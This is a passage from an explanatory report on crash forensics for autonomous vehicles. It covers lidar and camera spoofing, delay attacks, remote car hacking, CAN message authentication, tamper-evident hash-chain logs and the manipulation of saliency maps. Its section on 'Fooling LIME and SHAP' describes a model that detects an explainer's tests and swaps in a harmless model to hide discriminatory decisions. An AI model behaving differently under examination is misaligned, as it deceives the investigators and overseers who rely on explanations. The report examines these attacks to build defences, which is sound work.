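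The crashes again happened in simulators, where the attack caused a collision or a stop-sign violation in 97% of cases on average, while earlier delay attacks caused none. Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the object detector completely. Zhang and colleagues add that the projector needs dark surroundings and that the car's sensor fusion must rely mainly on the camera.

Delaying the lidar data could have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded lidar data by one second, software that combined lidar and cameras missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. Delay attacks can also arrive over a network. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) describes one hidden in the sensor data that vehicles send each other, so the evidence would be in those messages and not in the view from the windscreen.

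Whether a delay causes a crash depends on the rest of the system, including the factors Gu and colleagues list: the spare time in each cycle, existing limits on computation, and what the car does when a result is late. If a supervising program detects the missed deadline and stops the car, the attack causes a needless stop instead of a collision with an undetected pedestrian.

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of boxes before the software compares them, because the comparison takes a lot of computation. Limiting the final list to 100 objects doesn't help if the software has already compared thousands of boxes. But an early limit might discard a box that contains a real pedestrian. Explanation software can make the overload worse if it shares processors with perception and does more work for every object in view.

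### What the defences catch and how long they take

Defences built into the lidar are attractive because they add no work for the driving computer. Random timing makes it very hard to place false points precisely, and fingerprinting rejects many foreign pulses. But Sato and colleagues got past fingerprinting on two commercial lidars by flooding them with pulses, and in one outdoor test they hid a stationary car 12 m away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. They explain that manufacturers can't simply use longer codes, because more pulses mean more laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Fingerprinting would not stop a mirror attack either, because the reflected light comes from the car's own lidar.

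Software can check lidar data for physically implausible readings. A solid object blocks the laser, so points should not appear behind it, and a real vehicle doesn't jump several metres between scans. A removal attack leaves an unusual patch of random points. Sato and colleagues think this patch should be easy to recognise, but they did not test a detector for it.

Checks over time rely on attacks being hard to keep steady, but they slow the car's response. If the lidar scans ten times a second, requiring an object to appear in three scans adds a delay of 200 ms, twice the usual time budget. A car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 m in that time. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian would hit them at about 25 km/h.

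Comparing sensors can be quicker. A camera running at 30 images a second supplies a new one within 33 ms, plus processing time, and a phantom car in the lidar data should be missing from the image. Yahia and colleagues warn that in the dark, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects correctly, and a simple rule would dismiss the obstacle as a phantom. They also tried a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warm road and nothing unusual where the lidar showed the phantom car. They give example images but no detection rate, and they note that hot weather can reduce the contrast.

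The best-measured defence, from Nagata and colleagues (2026), compares the movement calculated from lidar with dead reckoning, an estimate based only on the car's own motion sensors. If the two disagree too much, the car ignores the lidar position and relies on dead reckoning until the attack ends. In simulation, the detector caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

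Those figures may overstate how well the detector would work on the road, where attacks are rare. If a tenth of the test data came from periods under attack, the detector would have raised a false alarm in about 0.45% of normal checks, or roughly 160 times an hour at ten checks a second. Many of those alarms would come in clusters, and a brief switch to dead reckoning is much less dangerous than an emergency stop. Still, a carmaker would need to know the false-alarm rate over thousands of hours of ordinary driving. The researchers give no running time for the detector and say that its settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

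Timing data are scarce, so it is difficult to say which defences would fit within 100 ms. The time pressure also depends on the type of attack. When checking for phantom objects, the car has to decide whether to brake before the check is complete. A check for hidden objects can run during normal driving and slow the car when part of the lidar's view becomes unreliable. This uses processing power but doesn't delay braking. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down as a simple response, as a human would in fog. Slowing down would reduce the harm from a real attack and make a false alarm tolerable, though an attacker could still use it to disrupt traffic.

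### Telling an attack from a fault

In the Autoware crash test, the software was in "Forward" mode because it detected nothing to follow. Replaying the lidar data would reproduce the mistake and seem to confirm that the road ahead had been clear.

An investigator therefore has to compare several kinds of evidence. Judging from how the attacks work, a missed pedestrian might leave these traces:

| Cause | Lidar points on the pedestrian | Camera images | Other clues |
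|---|---|---|---|
| Laser attack | Almost all missing, with random points around them | Pedestrian visible | The disturbance comes from one spot beside the road |
| Mirror | Missing, with plausible ground or open space instead | Mirror in front of the pedestrian | A mirror at the scene or in a bystander's video |
| Lidar fault | Missing | Pedestrian visible | Similar gaps elsewhere on the drive, or a fault code |
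| Ordinary misperception | Present | Pedestrian visible | A human or different software can find the pedestrian in the same data |

The lidar points are the most useful evidence for distinguishing an attack from ordinary misperception. Sato and colleagues found that they had to remove about 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the software completely. If a normal number of points remain, the software probably failed without a laser attack. The pedestrian would be missing from the list of detected objects in both cases, so that list can't be used to tell them apart.

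The direction of a disturbance can help distinguish an attack from a broken sensor. As a car approaches a laser 2 m to the side of its path, the laser's angle from straight ahead grows from about 1° at a distance of 100 m to 6° at 20 m and 22° at 5 m. A disturbance that moves across the lidar's view in this way suggests a fixed source outside the car, whereas a dirty or damaged part of the sensor would affect the same directions throughout.

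A log's timestamps can reveal a delay attack. If the log records only when the software finished detecting a pedestrian, the car may appear to have braked promptly. If it also recorded when the camera took the image, it would show that the detection was based on an image 2.5 seconds old.

### Which evidence survives

Camera images are the most likely of these data to survive in a standard record. Under the April draft of the UN rule, the record would include 7 seconds of images before a trigger. That is just long enough to cover the approach in an attack like the one on the test road, since a car at 60 km/h travels 110 m in 6.6 seconds. The images would show the pedestrian and perhaps a mirror. Humans can't see the laser beam, so witnesses might have noticed nothing, and an investigator would have to look for the equipment.

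Lidar points are normally saved only if the company keeps them in its engineering log. Storage space is a poor reason to discard them after a crash. At 1.5 million points a second and 16 bytes per point, 14 seconds of lidar data takes up 336 MB uncompressed, about three times as much as compressed video from eight cameras.

The most direct evidence of a laser attack would be the raw waveform, a record of the returning light's strength before the lidar converts it into points. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) proposed a detector that uses the waveform. But as Nagata and colleagues point out, most commercial lidars do not make it available, so even the carmaker may never have it.

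A flag that records when the lidar and cameras disagree would take only a few bytes, and investigators could use it to decide where to look. It could also trigger the car to save its lidar points. But as with near misses, a sensitive trigger would fill the recorder with harmless events, because sensors often disagree in the dark or in bad weather. The flag alone also can't identify the cause. Video from a shop or another vehicle may do so by showing a device or mirror beside the road, if the police collect it before the owner's system overwrites it.

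Investigators do not appear to have publicly attributed any road crash to sensor spoofing. In Tempe and Key Largo, the cars detected what they were about to hit, so both crashes can be explained without an attack. If a car detected nothing before a crash, the lack of a reported attack would be weaker evidence that none occurred, because an investigator with only a list of detected objects could easily mistake a laser attack for a perception error.

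## Network attacks and the integrity of the crash record

A laser attack needs equipment beside the road, but in July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that an attacker could interfere with a car's driving functions over the mobile phone network. Earlier researchers had sent false messages inside cars, but critics objected that this required physical access. Valasek and Miller (2015) met that objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* by attacking an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee remotely.

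The researchers got in through the Jeep's entertainment unit, which had a mobile data connection. Some of these units ran services that accepted connections from the Sprint network, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). The unit was also linked to the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes, so an intruder who controlled the unit could send messages on that network. The researchers could disable the transmission and, at low speeds, stop the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. They could also track the car's location.

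Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install software that closed the services. It also had remote access blocked within the mobile network, which protected owners who hadn't yet installed the update. The company said it knew of no malicious attack on its vehicles. In 2016, Miller and Valasek used a physical connection to overcome some of the limits that had confined attacks to low speeds. They and the company disagreed about whether the fixes ruled out doing the same remotely.

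### What intruders reached in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent attacks began on company servers. In November 2026, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah, who had published an attack on Subaru's connected-car service in January 2025, described attacks on two unnamed car brands. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the brands' login servers still accepted a default administrator password. The researchers took over a test customer's account, then unlocked and started that customer's car through the ordinary app. They wrote that they could have done the same to any account on the affected systems. Both companies fixed the fault about two hours after hearing of it.

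An investigator might struggle to recognise this kind of attack from the car's records, because the unlock command came through a valid account. The evidence would be on the server, in the change of login details. In their write-ups, neither researcher says whether anyone checked for earlier malicious use.

Other attacks in 2026 did not reach the brakes or steering either. *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (Paganini, 2026) describes remote control of a pickup's lights and audio, and surveillance of its cabin. *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) covers a weakness in models from brands including Honda and Toyota. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports research attributing more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars to outside apps, websites and cloud services.

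There seems to be no public report of anyone breaking into a robotaxi's driving computer or its remote-assistance service. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not disclose a break-in or even notice one. An intruder in the company servers that robotaxis depend on could reach many cars at once, along with any crash data the company stores. *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* (McManus, 2026) reports a survey of security engineers in the British car industry, most of whom expect cars to become more vulnerable within three years. Their work may incline them to expect trouble.

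### Why the car's network does not identify senders

Most cars connect their small computers, called control units, through a controller area network (CAN), a design that dates from the 1980s. All units on a CAN share one pair of wires and receive every message. Each message starts with an identifier that indicates its content, such as a brake request, and its priority. Normally only one unit uses each identifier, but the original standard doesn't enforce this. If an intruder controls the entertainment unit and sends a message with the brake request's identifier, the brake unit cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

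Message authentication adds a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Including a counter in the calculation lets the receiver also reject a valid message that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

The difficulty is space, because a classic CAN message holds at most 8 bytes of data. AUTOSAR, an industry standard for car software, suggests a 24-bit tag, according to Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Kicking CAN Down the Road*, a survey of 150 papers on CAN security. Suppose each message also needs 8 bits for the counter, making 4 extra bytes. Apart from its data, a basic message takes 44 bits, and a gap of at least 3 bits follows it:

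message length in bits = 47 + 8 × bytes of data

The table applies this to a network that carries 500,000 bits and 3,000 equal-sized messages a second. It leaves out some extra bits that CAN inserts for timing.

| Message | Bits | Time on the network | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes of data, no tag | 71 | 142 µs | 43% |
| 3 bytes of data, tag and counter | 103 | 206 µs | 62% |
| 6 bytes of data, no tag | 95 | 190 µs | 57% |
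| 6 bytes of data, tag and counter, in two messages | 174 | 348 µs | 104% |

The added delay hardly matters, since even in the last row a car at 29 m/s travels less than 5 mm farther. Network capacity is the main constraint. Three bytes of data fit in one message with the tag, but 6 bytes need a second message, which pushes the total above what the network can carry. Engineers would have to protect only the most important messages or use a faster network. Small control units may also take too long to check a tag on every message.

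A short tag is enough for this purpose. An intruder who guesses a tag at random has a 1 in 2²⁴ (1 in 16.8 million) chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, one guess would succeed about every 4.7 hours, and the many bad tags would reveal the attack long before that.

Shared keys are a more serious weakness. Wagner, Basels and colleagues (2025), in *Caiba*, point out that most such schemes give a group of control units the same key, so an intruder who takes over one unit can forge messages from any other unit in the group. Digital signatures would solve this, because only the sender holds the signing key, but a typical 64-byte signature would fill eight CAN messages. In another method, the sender reveals the key after sending the message. If the key arrives 20 ms later, the brake unit must either wait for it, during which time a car at 29 m/s travels 0.6 m, or brake before it can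 verify the command.

Wagner and colleagues propose adding a device that rewrites part of each tag while the message is still on the wires. Receivers get a valid tag only if the message came from the right unit, and the device can't create valid tags on its own. Their prototype worked with real control units and was over 99.99% reliable. The method needs no extra space in the message, but a carmaker would have to add the device and modify every sender that uses it.

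An authentication tag doesn't help if an intruder takes over the brake unit itself and sends false readings under the unit's name. Nor does it stop an intruder from flooding the network with high-priority messages to block others. Serag and colleagues found that only 5 of the 107 papers proposing defences focused on keeping the network available.

Newer networks remove the shortage of space. CAN XL, the latest version, allows up to 2,048 bytes of data per message, according to an industry newsletter (Lennartsson, 2026). With suitable hardware, it can carry up to 20 million bits a second, according to the trade association CAN in Automation. A 16-byte tag would take 6.4 µs at that speed. But Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven new flaws in the standard, which also keeps the known weaknesses of the older versions. An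 intruder who already controls one unit could replace another's messages or take it offline. Few production cars use CAN XL yet, so there is still time to change the standard.

### Detecting an intruder without disabling the brakes

Intrusion detection systems flag messages that don't fit the network's normal behaviour. If a brake message normally arrives every 20 ms and one arrives after 7 ms, a second unit may be sending it. Other detectors check whether a message's content is plausible, or measure small voltage differences that distinguish one control unit from another. Serag and colleagues describe methods that can locate a sender along the wires to within 10 cm.

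A car sends so many messages that even a very accurate detector will raise false alarms. At 3,000 messages a second, an error rate of one in a million produces about 11 false alarms an hour. That is far too many for the car to make an emergency stop each time.

A detector that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but gives the attacker more time. If suspicious messages arrive every 20 ms and the detector waits for three, it responds 40 ms after the first, by which time a car moving at 29 m/s has travelled about 1.2 m. Wagner and colleagues warn that detectors often raise the alarm only after a series of false messages, when the harm may already have happened.

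The right response to a suspected attack depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A monitoring device can interrupt one suspicious message so that every receiver discards it. If the message was genuine, the next one arrives 20 ms later, so interrupting immediately is reasonable, especially when the tag is also wrong. Disabling a whole control unit requires much stronger evidence. Serag and colleagues give the example of a brake unit attacking the entertainment unit, where switching off the brake unit would be worse than the attack.

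The car can save evidence immediately. In the example with 3-byte messages and tags, all the traffic on the network comes to about 39 kB a second, or half a megabyte in 14 seconds. An investigator could use the saved traffic to check which commands had valid tags. A command with an invalid tag may have come from a device that someone attached to the wires. A valid tag is less informative where units share a key, because any of them could have sent the command. Voltage measurements might then identify the sender, if the car saved them.

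### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

An intruder, a car owner or a manufacturer may also want to change the record after a crash. A hash function makes such changes detectable by turning any amount of data into a short code, 32 bytes long in a common version. Even a slight change to the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same code.

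A hash chain includes the previous code in each calculation:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the new log entry, h_{i-1} is the previous code, || joins the two, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. In the table, someone changes the second entry of a crash log to make it look as if the car had braked. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original record | Original code | Record after the edit | Recalculated code |
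|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian detected | 7c1e | Pedestrian detected | 7c1e |
| 2 | No braking requested | a904 | Hard braking requested | 3f6b |
| 3 | Collision | 52d8 | Collision | e07a |

If the editor leaves the old codes in place, the second entry will no longer match its code. If they replace only the second code, the third code will no longer match. Because the hash function is public, they can recalculate every code from the second onwards, and the log will then look consistent. But the final code will be e07a instead of 52d8, so an investigator with a reliable copy of the original final code can detect a change anywhere in the log.

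A digital signature is one way to make that final code reliable. The recorder signs the code with a private key held in a protected chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who edits the log without the private key can't sign the new code, but the manufacturer can if it keeps a copy of the key.

A trusted time service limits this. It receives the code, adds the time and signs both, which proves that the log existed by then. A company that rewrote a January log in June could not get a January timestamp for the new version. The timestamp doesn't show that the car's own clock was right when it recorded the crash.

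Outside copies provide further protection, because anyone altering the record would have to change those too. The copies can contain only a 32-byte code and a 64-byte signature for each second, which come to about 2.8 MB over an eight-hour day, compared with 230 GB for compressed video from eight cameras. A regulator or insurer could hold the codes without being able to watch the video.

If the car sends only one code a second, however, a crash that cuts its connection could leave up to a second of entries with no code stored outside the car. In Tempe, most of Uber's braking delay fell within the last second before the impact. Sending a code every 100 ms would shorten the gap and need ten times as much data, but that is still only 28 MB a day.

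The amount of computing needed depends on what the car saves. A processor core that can hash 500 MB a second would spend under 2% of its time hashing compressed video from eight cameras, but couldn't keep up with 770 MB a second of uncompressed camera and lidar data. A separate chip could do the hashing and signing so that neither delays the driving software.

### What a signed log can't prove

A signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since the recorder signed it, but not that the entry was true. If a laser hides a pedestrian from the lidar, the recorder will save and sign lidar data that show no pedestrian. An intruder who controls the driving computer could also send false data to the recorder. Connecting the recorder directly to the car's network would let it save wheel speeds and brake commands from other units, which an investigator could compare with the driving computer's data.

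The chain also can't reveal data that never entered it. Software could leave out an embarrassing message before the recorder calculates a code. If the recorder adds an entry every 100 ms, investigators would notice if it stopped, but not if one entry contained less than it should. Someone could also cut off the end of a log. The remaining codes would still match, and only a copy of a later code stored elsewhere would show that entries were missing.

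A chain also doesn't make anyone keep the data. Fikar's *Robotaxi pomáhá zlodějům* describes a burglar who left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo car in January 2026. When a court order for the cabin video came in April, Waymo had already deleted it. A copy of the video's 32-byte code held outside Waymo could have proved that the video once existed and authenticated another copy, but nobody can reconstruct a video from its code. Such a code would have shortened Tesla's dispute over the Key Largo snapshot, though the plaintiffs would still have needed the file.

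Privacy measures can complicate the check. According to Fikar, Waymo blurs faces and number plates in the outside video it uses to improve its AI. Blurring changes the video's code, so the edit looks like tampering unless the company keeps the original or adds a signed entry describing the change.

### Whether a blockchain would help

A blockchain is a hash chain of which many participants hold copies and agree on each addition. Guo, Meamari and Shen (2018), in *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapt the idea to crashes. Bitcoin's method of agreeing takes about ten minutes per block, so they replace it with a vote among nearby cars:

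1. The cars in the crash send a short-range radio request to cars close enough to have witnessed it.
2. Both groups broadcast their locations, event recorder data, times and hash codes over the mobile network.
3. Other cars served by the same mobile base station form a group of verifiers, which check that the data match the codes.
4. If enough verifiers sign, for example three out of four, the lead verifier creates a new block and sends it to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

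The evidence from other cars is the most useful part. If the crashed car reports 20 mph but three witnesses measured a higher speed, its speed sensor was probably faulty or someone changed the data. The verifiers add less, because they weren't at the scene and matching codes only show that the data arrived unchanged.

The vote is also less independent than it looks in a city where one company runs most of the connected cars. Suppose the system picks four verifiers at random, needs three signatures, and 60% of the eligible cars belong to the company under investigation. The chance that its own cars could approve a block without anyone else is:

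4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.48

If only 10% of the cars were dishonest, the chance would be about 0.4%. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing verifiers by reputation, but a large robotaxi fleet could easily have good scores.

On an empty road there may be no witnesses or verifiers, in which case the scheme creates no block. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that investigators would then have only the crashed car's own recorder. They had not yet tested the system, even on an experimental network.

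File size would be another problem. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) cites rates of 20 to 40 MB a second for cameras and 10 to 70 MB a second for lidar. A 14-second clip of both would take up 0.4 to 1.5 GB per car, far too much to broadcast to every verifier. A practical blockchain would hold the codes and store the files elsewhere, as a signed log with outside copies already does.

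The simpler log is the better choice for most crashes. Guo and colleagues' design already relies on a government department to register the cars and store the blocks, so that department could receive signed codes directly. A second copy with an insurer or court would protect against a dishonest official. The one real advantage of the blockchain proposal is that investigators can request data from nearby cars, and they could still do that without a blockchain.

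### Giving investigators access without helping intruders

*In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (Veitas and Delaere, 2018) calls for a crash recorder that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data. These aims can conflict, because encryption that protects the data from thieves also blocks an investigator who doesn't have the key. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues note, the data may be spread across several devices in the car, so an investigator may need more than one means of access.

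The usual diagnostic port is a poor model for giving investigators access to crash records. Serag and colleagues explain that tools connected to it can read a control unit's memory, but can also use the same protocol to rewrite the unit's software or disable some of its functions. Carmakers can require a tool to authenticate itself first, though weak or repeated keys make that check easier to defeat. An investigator copying a crash record should need only read access.

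A safer interface would be read-only, with hardware that prevents commands from passing through it to the brakes or steering. Each tool would have its own key, so that an authority could revoke a stolen tool's key without locking out the other tools. The recorder would add every access to the hash chain, whether by a police officer, a service technician or a thief, so investigators could later see when the record was opened and which tool was used.

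Remote access is more convenient than a physical port but riskier. *Unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026) states that connected-car systems need a mix of administration tools, and describes how two researchers got in through weaknesses around such tools. A website where police could download any car's crash data would be another such tool, with access to many cars, whereas someone who breaks into a physical port gets only one car's record. Investigators can reach the wreck after most crashes, so a local interface should be the default. The car could still send signed codes to outside bodies, because sending data out doesn't require accepting commands from them.

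Investigators can't get the data from the car itself if the crash destroys the recorder or the company repairs the car first. They would then need an uploaded copy. Its custodian could encrypt the copy so that opening it requires keys from two parties, such as a regulator and a court. This would stop one stolen password from exposing everyone's data, but it would slow down urgent investigations.

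### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. In the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. It doesn't bind companies operating robotaxis only in the United States.

The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks during development, during production and after sale. The manufacturer must monitor cars on the road for attacks and new vulnerabilities, using vehicle data and logs where appropriate, and respond within a reasonable time. It must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on company servers and the manipulation of event logs, so manufacturers should be looking for risks like the default password Curry and Shah found.

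The car must have measures to detect and prevent attacks, and a "data forensic capability" for analysing attempted or successful ones. The regulation doesn't specify a hash chain, a standard file format or how many seconds of network traffic to save. It also doesn't give crash investigators or injured people the right to read the data. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement with a log that only its engineers can interpret.

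Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that existing cybersecurity standards may not suit AI components. A sticker can make a camera misread a sign without any break-in, so a monitor that checks only for strange network messages would miss the attack.

The DSSAD, the recorder in Regulation No. 185, could supply the standard record that Regulation No. 155 lacks. But an intrusion that causes no collision or fallback may appear only in the manufacturer's security log. After a crash, an investigator would need both records, with matching clocks, to tell whether a strange command came before or after the car braked. A small addition to the rules would require every DSSAD trigger to preserve the security log for the same period and put both records in one signed chain.

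## Experiments on whether explanation methods survive manipulation

A signed log can prove that nobody altered the camera images after a crash, but not which parts of those images made the software brake or carry on. If a single neural network drives the car, investigators have no messages between modules to read. Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are a common way to summarise what the network did by scoring each part of the input. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, include these maps among the ways to explain end-to-end driving models, and argue that explanations can help with safety analysis as well as public trust. Whether the maps help depends on whether they are right and how easily someone with a motive could make them wrong.

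### From a gradient to a map

Suppose a network gives an image a score S for "pedestrian". The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, giving how fast the score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. The simplest map, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, define it, divides the size of each slope by the total:

importance of pixel j = |∂S/∂x_j| ÷ Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|

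If an image had three pixels with slopes of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, their importance would be 60%, 30% and 10%. The computer can get every slope with one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels there are.

A slope measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose the network passes its evidence z for a pedestrian's shape through the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which levels off near 1. At z = 6 the result is 0.998, but the slope is about a hundredth of what it was at z = 0. A weak clue elsewhere in the image could then dominate the map, even though the pedestrian is unmistakable, because the clue's effect hasn't levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one, which counts the whole rise toward the pedestrian's shape. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 steps along the path, which takes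 about 100 times as much computing as calculating a single slope.

### How Shapley values share the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they measure what happens when inputs are added in different orders. The value for input i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is each possible group of inputs without i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's output when only that group is present.

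In an invented example, a driving model outputs a braking command of 6 m/s² when it detects a pedestrian (P), the brake lights of the car ahead (L) and a wet road (W). The command is 0 with no inputs or W alone, 3 with L alone or L and W, 4 with P alone, and 5 with P and either L or W. The table shows how much braking each input adds for every order in which the inputs can be added.

| Order | Pedestrian adds | Brake lights add | Wet road adds |
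|---|---|---|---|
| P, L, W | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| P, W, L | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| L, P, W | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| L, W, P | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| W, P, L | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| W, L, P | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3.5** | **2** | **0.5** |

The three values add up to 6. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that this is the only additive way of sharing credit that meets three conditions: the credits account for the whole output, an absent input gets none, and an input's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

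Even when those conditions hold, a Shapley value is not a counterfactual. The brake lights have a Shapley value of 2 m/s², but without them the model would still have requested 5 m/s², only 1 m/s² less than it did. An investigator who wants to know what would have happened without the brake lights needs the 5 m/s² figure.

Each extra input doubles the number of groups, because every existing group can include it or leave it out. Computing exact values for n inputs therefore takes 2^n model runs, which is 8 for three inputs and over a million for 20. Programs usually estimate the values from a sample of groups instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the methods for doing this. The table assumes that one forward pass takes 16 ms, as perception does in *Beyond Planning*, that a backward pass takes twice as long, and that the passes run one after another.

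| Method | Work for one image | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 48 ms |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 100 of each | 4.8 s |
| Sampled Shapley values | 2,000 forward passes | 32 s |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 inputs | 2²⁰ forward passes | 4.7 hours |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 inputs | 2⁵⁰ forward passes | About 570,000 years |

Only the gradient map fits within a 100 ms limit, and it would use nearly half of that time. Actual times can be longer. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) measured an average of 52 seconds per scene for integrated gradients on lidar data, using 25 steps on an older graphics card. These times hardly matter after a crash. Computing sampled Shapley values for 14 seconds of images, at ten images per second, would take about 75 minutes.

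### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether small changes to an image could alter its map while the network still gave the right label. They used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A program adjusted the pixels up to 300 times, each time in the direction that changed the map most.

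Even after random changes of that size, the new maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels with the originals. A viewer would notice less change than that figure suggests, because random noise left the overall shape of the maps much the same. The deliberate changes were more serious. For one correctly labelled picture of a trailer truck, the program moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it.

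The researchers stress that the maps were still correct, since each one measured the network's sensitivity at the image it was given. The network itself was fragile, so a crash investigator may find that a correct map of one frame is a poor guide to the next, even if the two frames look identical.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the false map in advance. Their program adjusted an image to make this sum as small as possible:

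(distance from the chosen map)² + γ × (change in the network's output)²

The number γ sets how strongly the program keeps the network's output from changing. The experiments covered six explanation methods, with 100 images each. The network's label never changed, and the typical change in its output was around 0.001. A photograph of a dog ended up with the explanation map of a cat, and another map spelled out a message saying it had been manipulated.

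A hillside analogy helps explain why this works. The network's output is the height, and the gradient is the uphill direction. Someone who walks along a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction swings round where the line bends sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in a normalised gradient map is at most the sharpest curvature times the distance along the contour. Many networks use a function with a kink at zero, which produces very sharp bends.

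Their remedy is to replace the kink with a smooth curve, but only when computing the explanation. This recovered the original maps with one forward and one backward pass, whereas averaging the maps of noisy copies takes 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map too, though with much less success. The smoothed map also describes a slightly different network from the one that drove the car, which is a drawback for investigators.

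Researchers are still developing attacks on attribution maps, such as *eXIAA* (2025). But Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues edited digital files with full knowledge of the network. An attacker beside the road would have a far harder task, because the pattern would have to be just as precise when captured by a moving camera. Someone who holds the image file after the crash could edit it more easily, but a digital signature made while the car was driving would expose the change.

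### A model that behaves differently under examination

A company may have more reason than any outsider to want a misleading explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a model could hide its real basis from two popular explainers. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's method of estimating Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. Both make many altered copies of an input and record how the model responds. The altered copies often look unlike real data, so Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them and combined two models:

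- If the input looks genuine, the real model decides.
- If the input looks like an explainer's test, a harmless model decides.

A diesel car with a defeat device works the same way when it cleans its exhaust only during an emissions test.

The real models in the experiment discriminated, deciding by race alone for 6,172 criminal defendants and 1,994 communities, and by gender alone for 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset for testing. The table gives results for the simplest disguise, in which the harmless model relied on one innocuous feature.

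| Data | LIME no longer ranked the real basis first | SHAP no longer ranked the real basis first | Decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise against LIME changed none of the model's decisions, but the one against SHAP changed a quarter of its decisions about communities, which a driving company could hardly accept. The experiment also used tables with named columns, which are much simpler than video.

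Gradient maps don't need altered copies of the input, but they have a related weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's slopes in directions that lead away from realistic data can be changed to any value without changing its outputs on that data. A gradient map includes those slopes, so a company could retrain a model to produce innocent-looking maps without changing how it drives.

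The disguise against LIME and SHAP failed when the detector couldn't distinguish the explainer's tests from real data, so investigators could counter it by making their tests realistic. To find out whether a driving model responded to a pedestrian, they could use a simulator to redraw the street without the pedestrian instead of covering the person with a grey patch. Such tests resemble the causal replay that ROCAS performs, and they take more work than running an off-the-shelf explainer.

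### Misleading maps without an attacker

There seems to be no public example of a driving model built to deceive an explainer, and explanation maps that are wrong by accident are a more likely problem. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which concerns software that labels each part of a road scene, describes two checks from earlier research. One replaces the network's learned numbers with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. If a map stays the same after either change, it doesn't reflect what the network learned. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, passed both checks, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed.

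Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a saliency map can depend on the network's training and still be wrong about a particular decision. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites research in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy never used, giving people a "false sense of security". After a crash, such a map could lead an investigator to blame a lane marking for a swerve that had another cause.

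### Why training against attack can clear up the map

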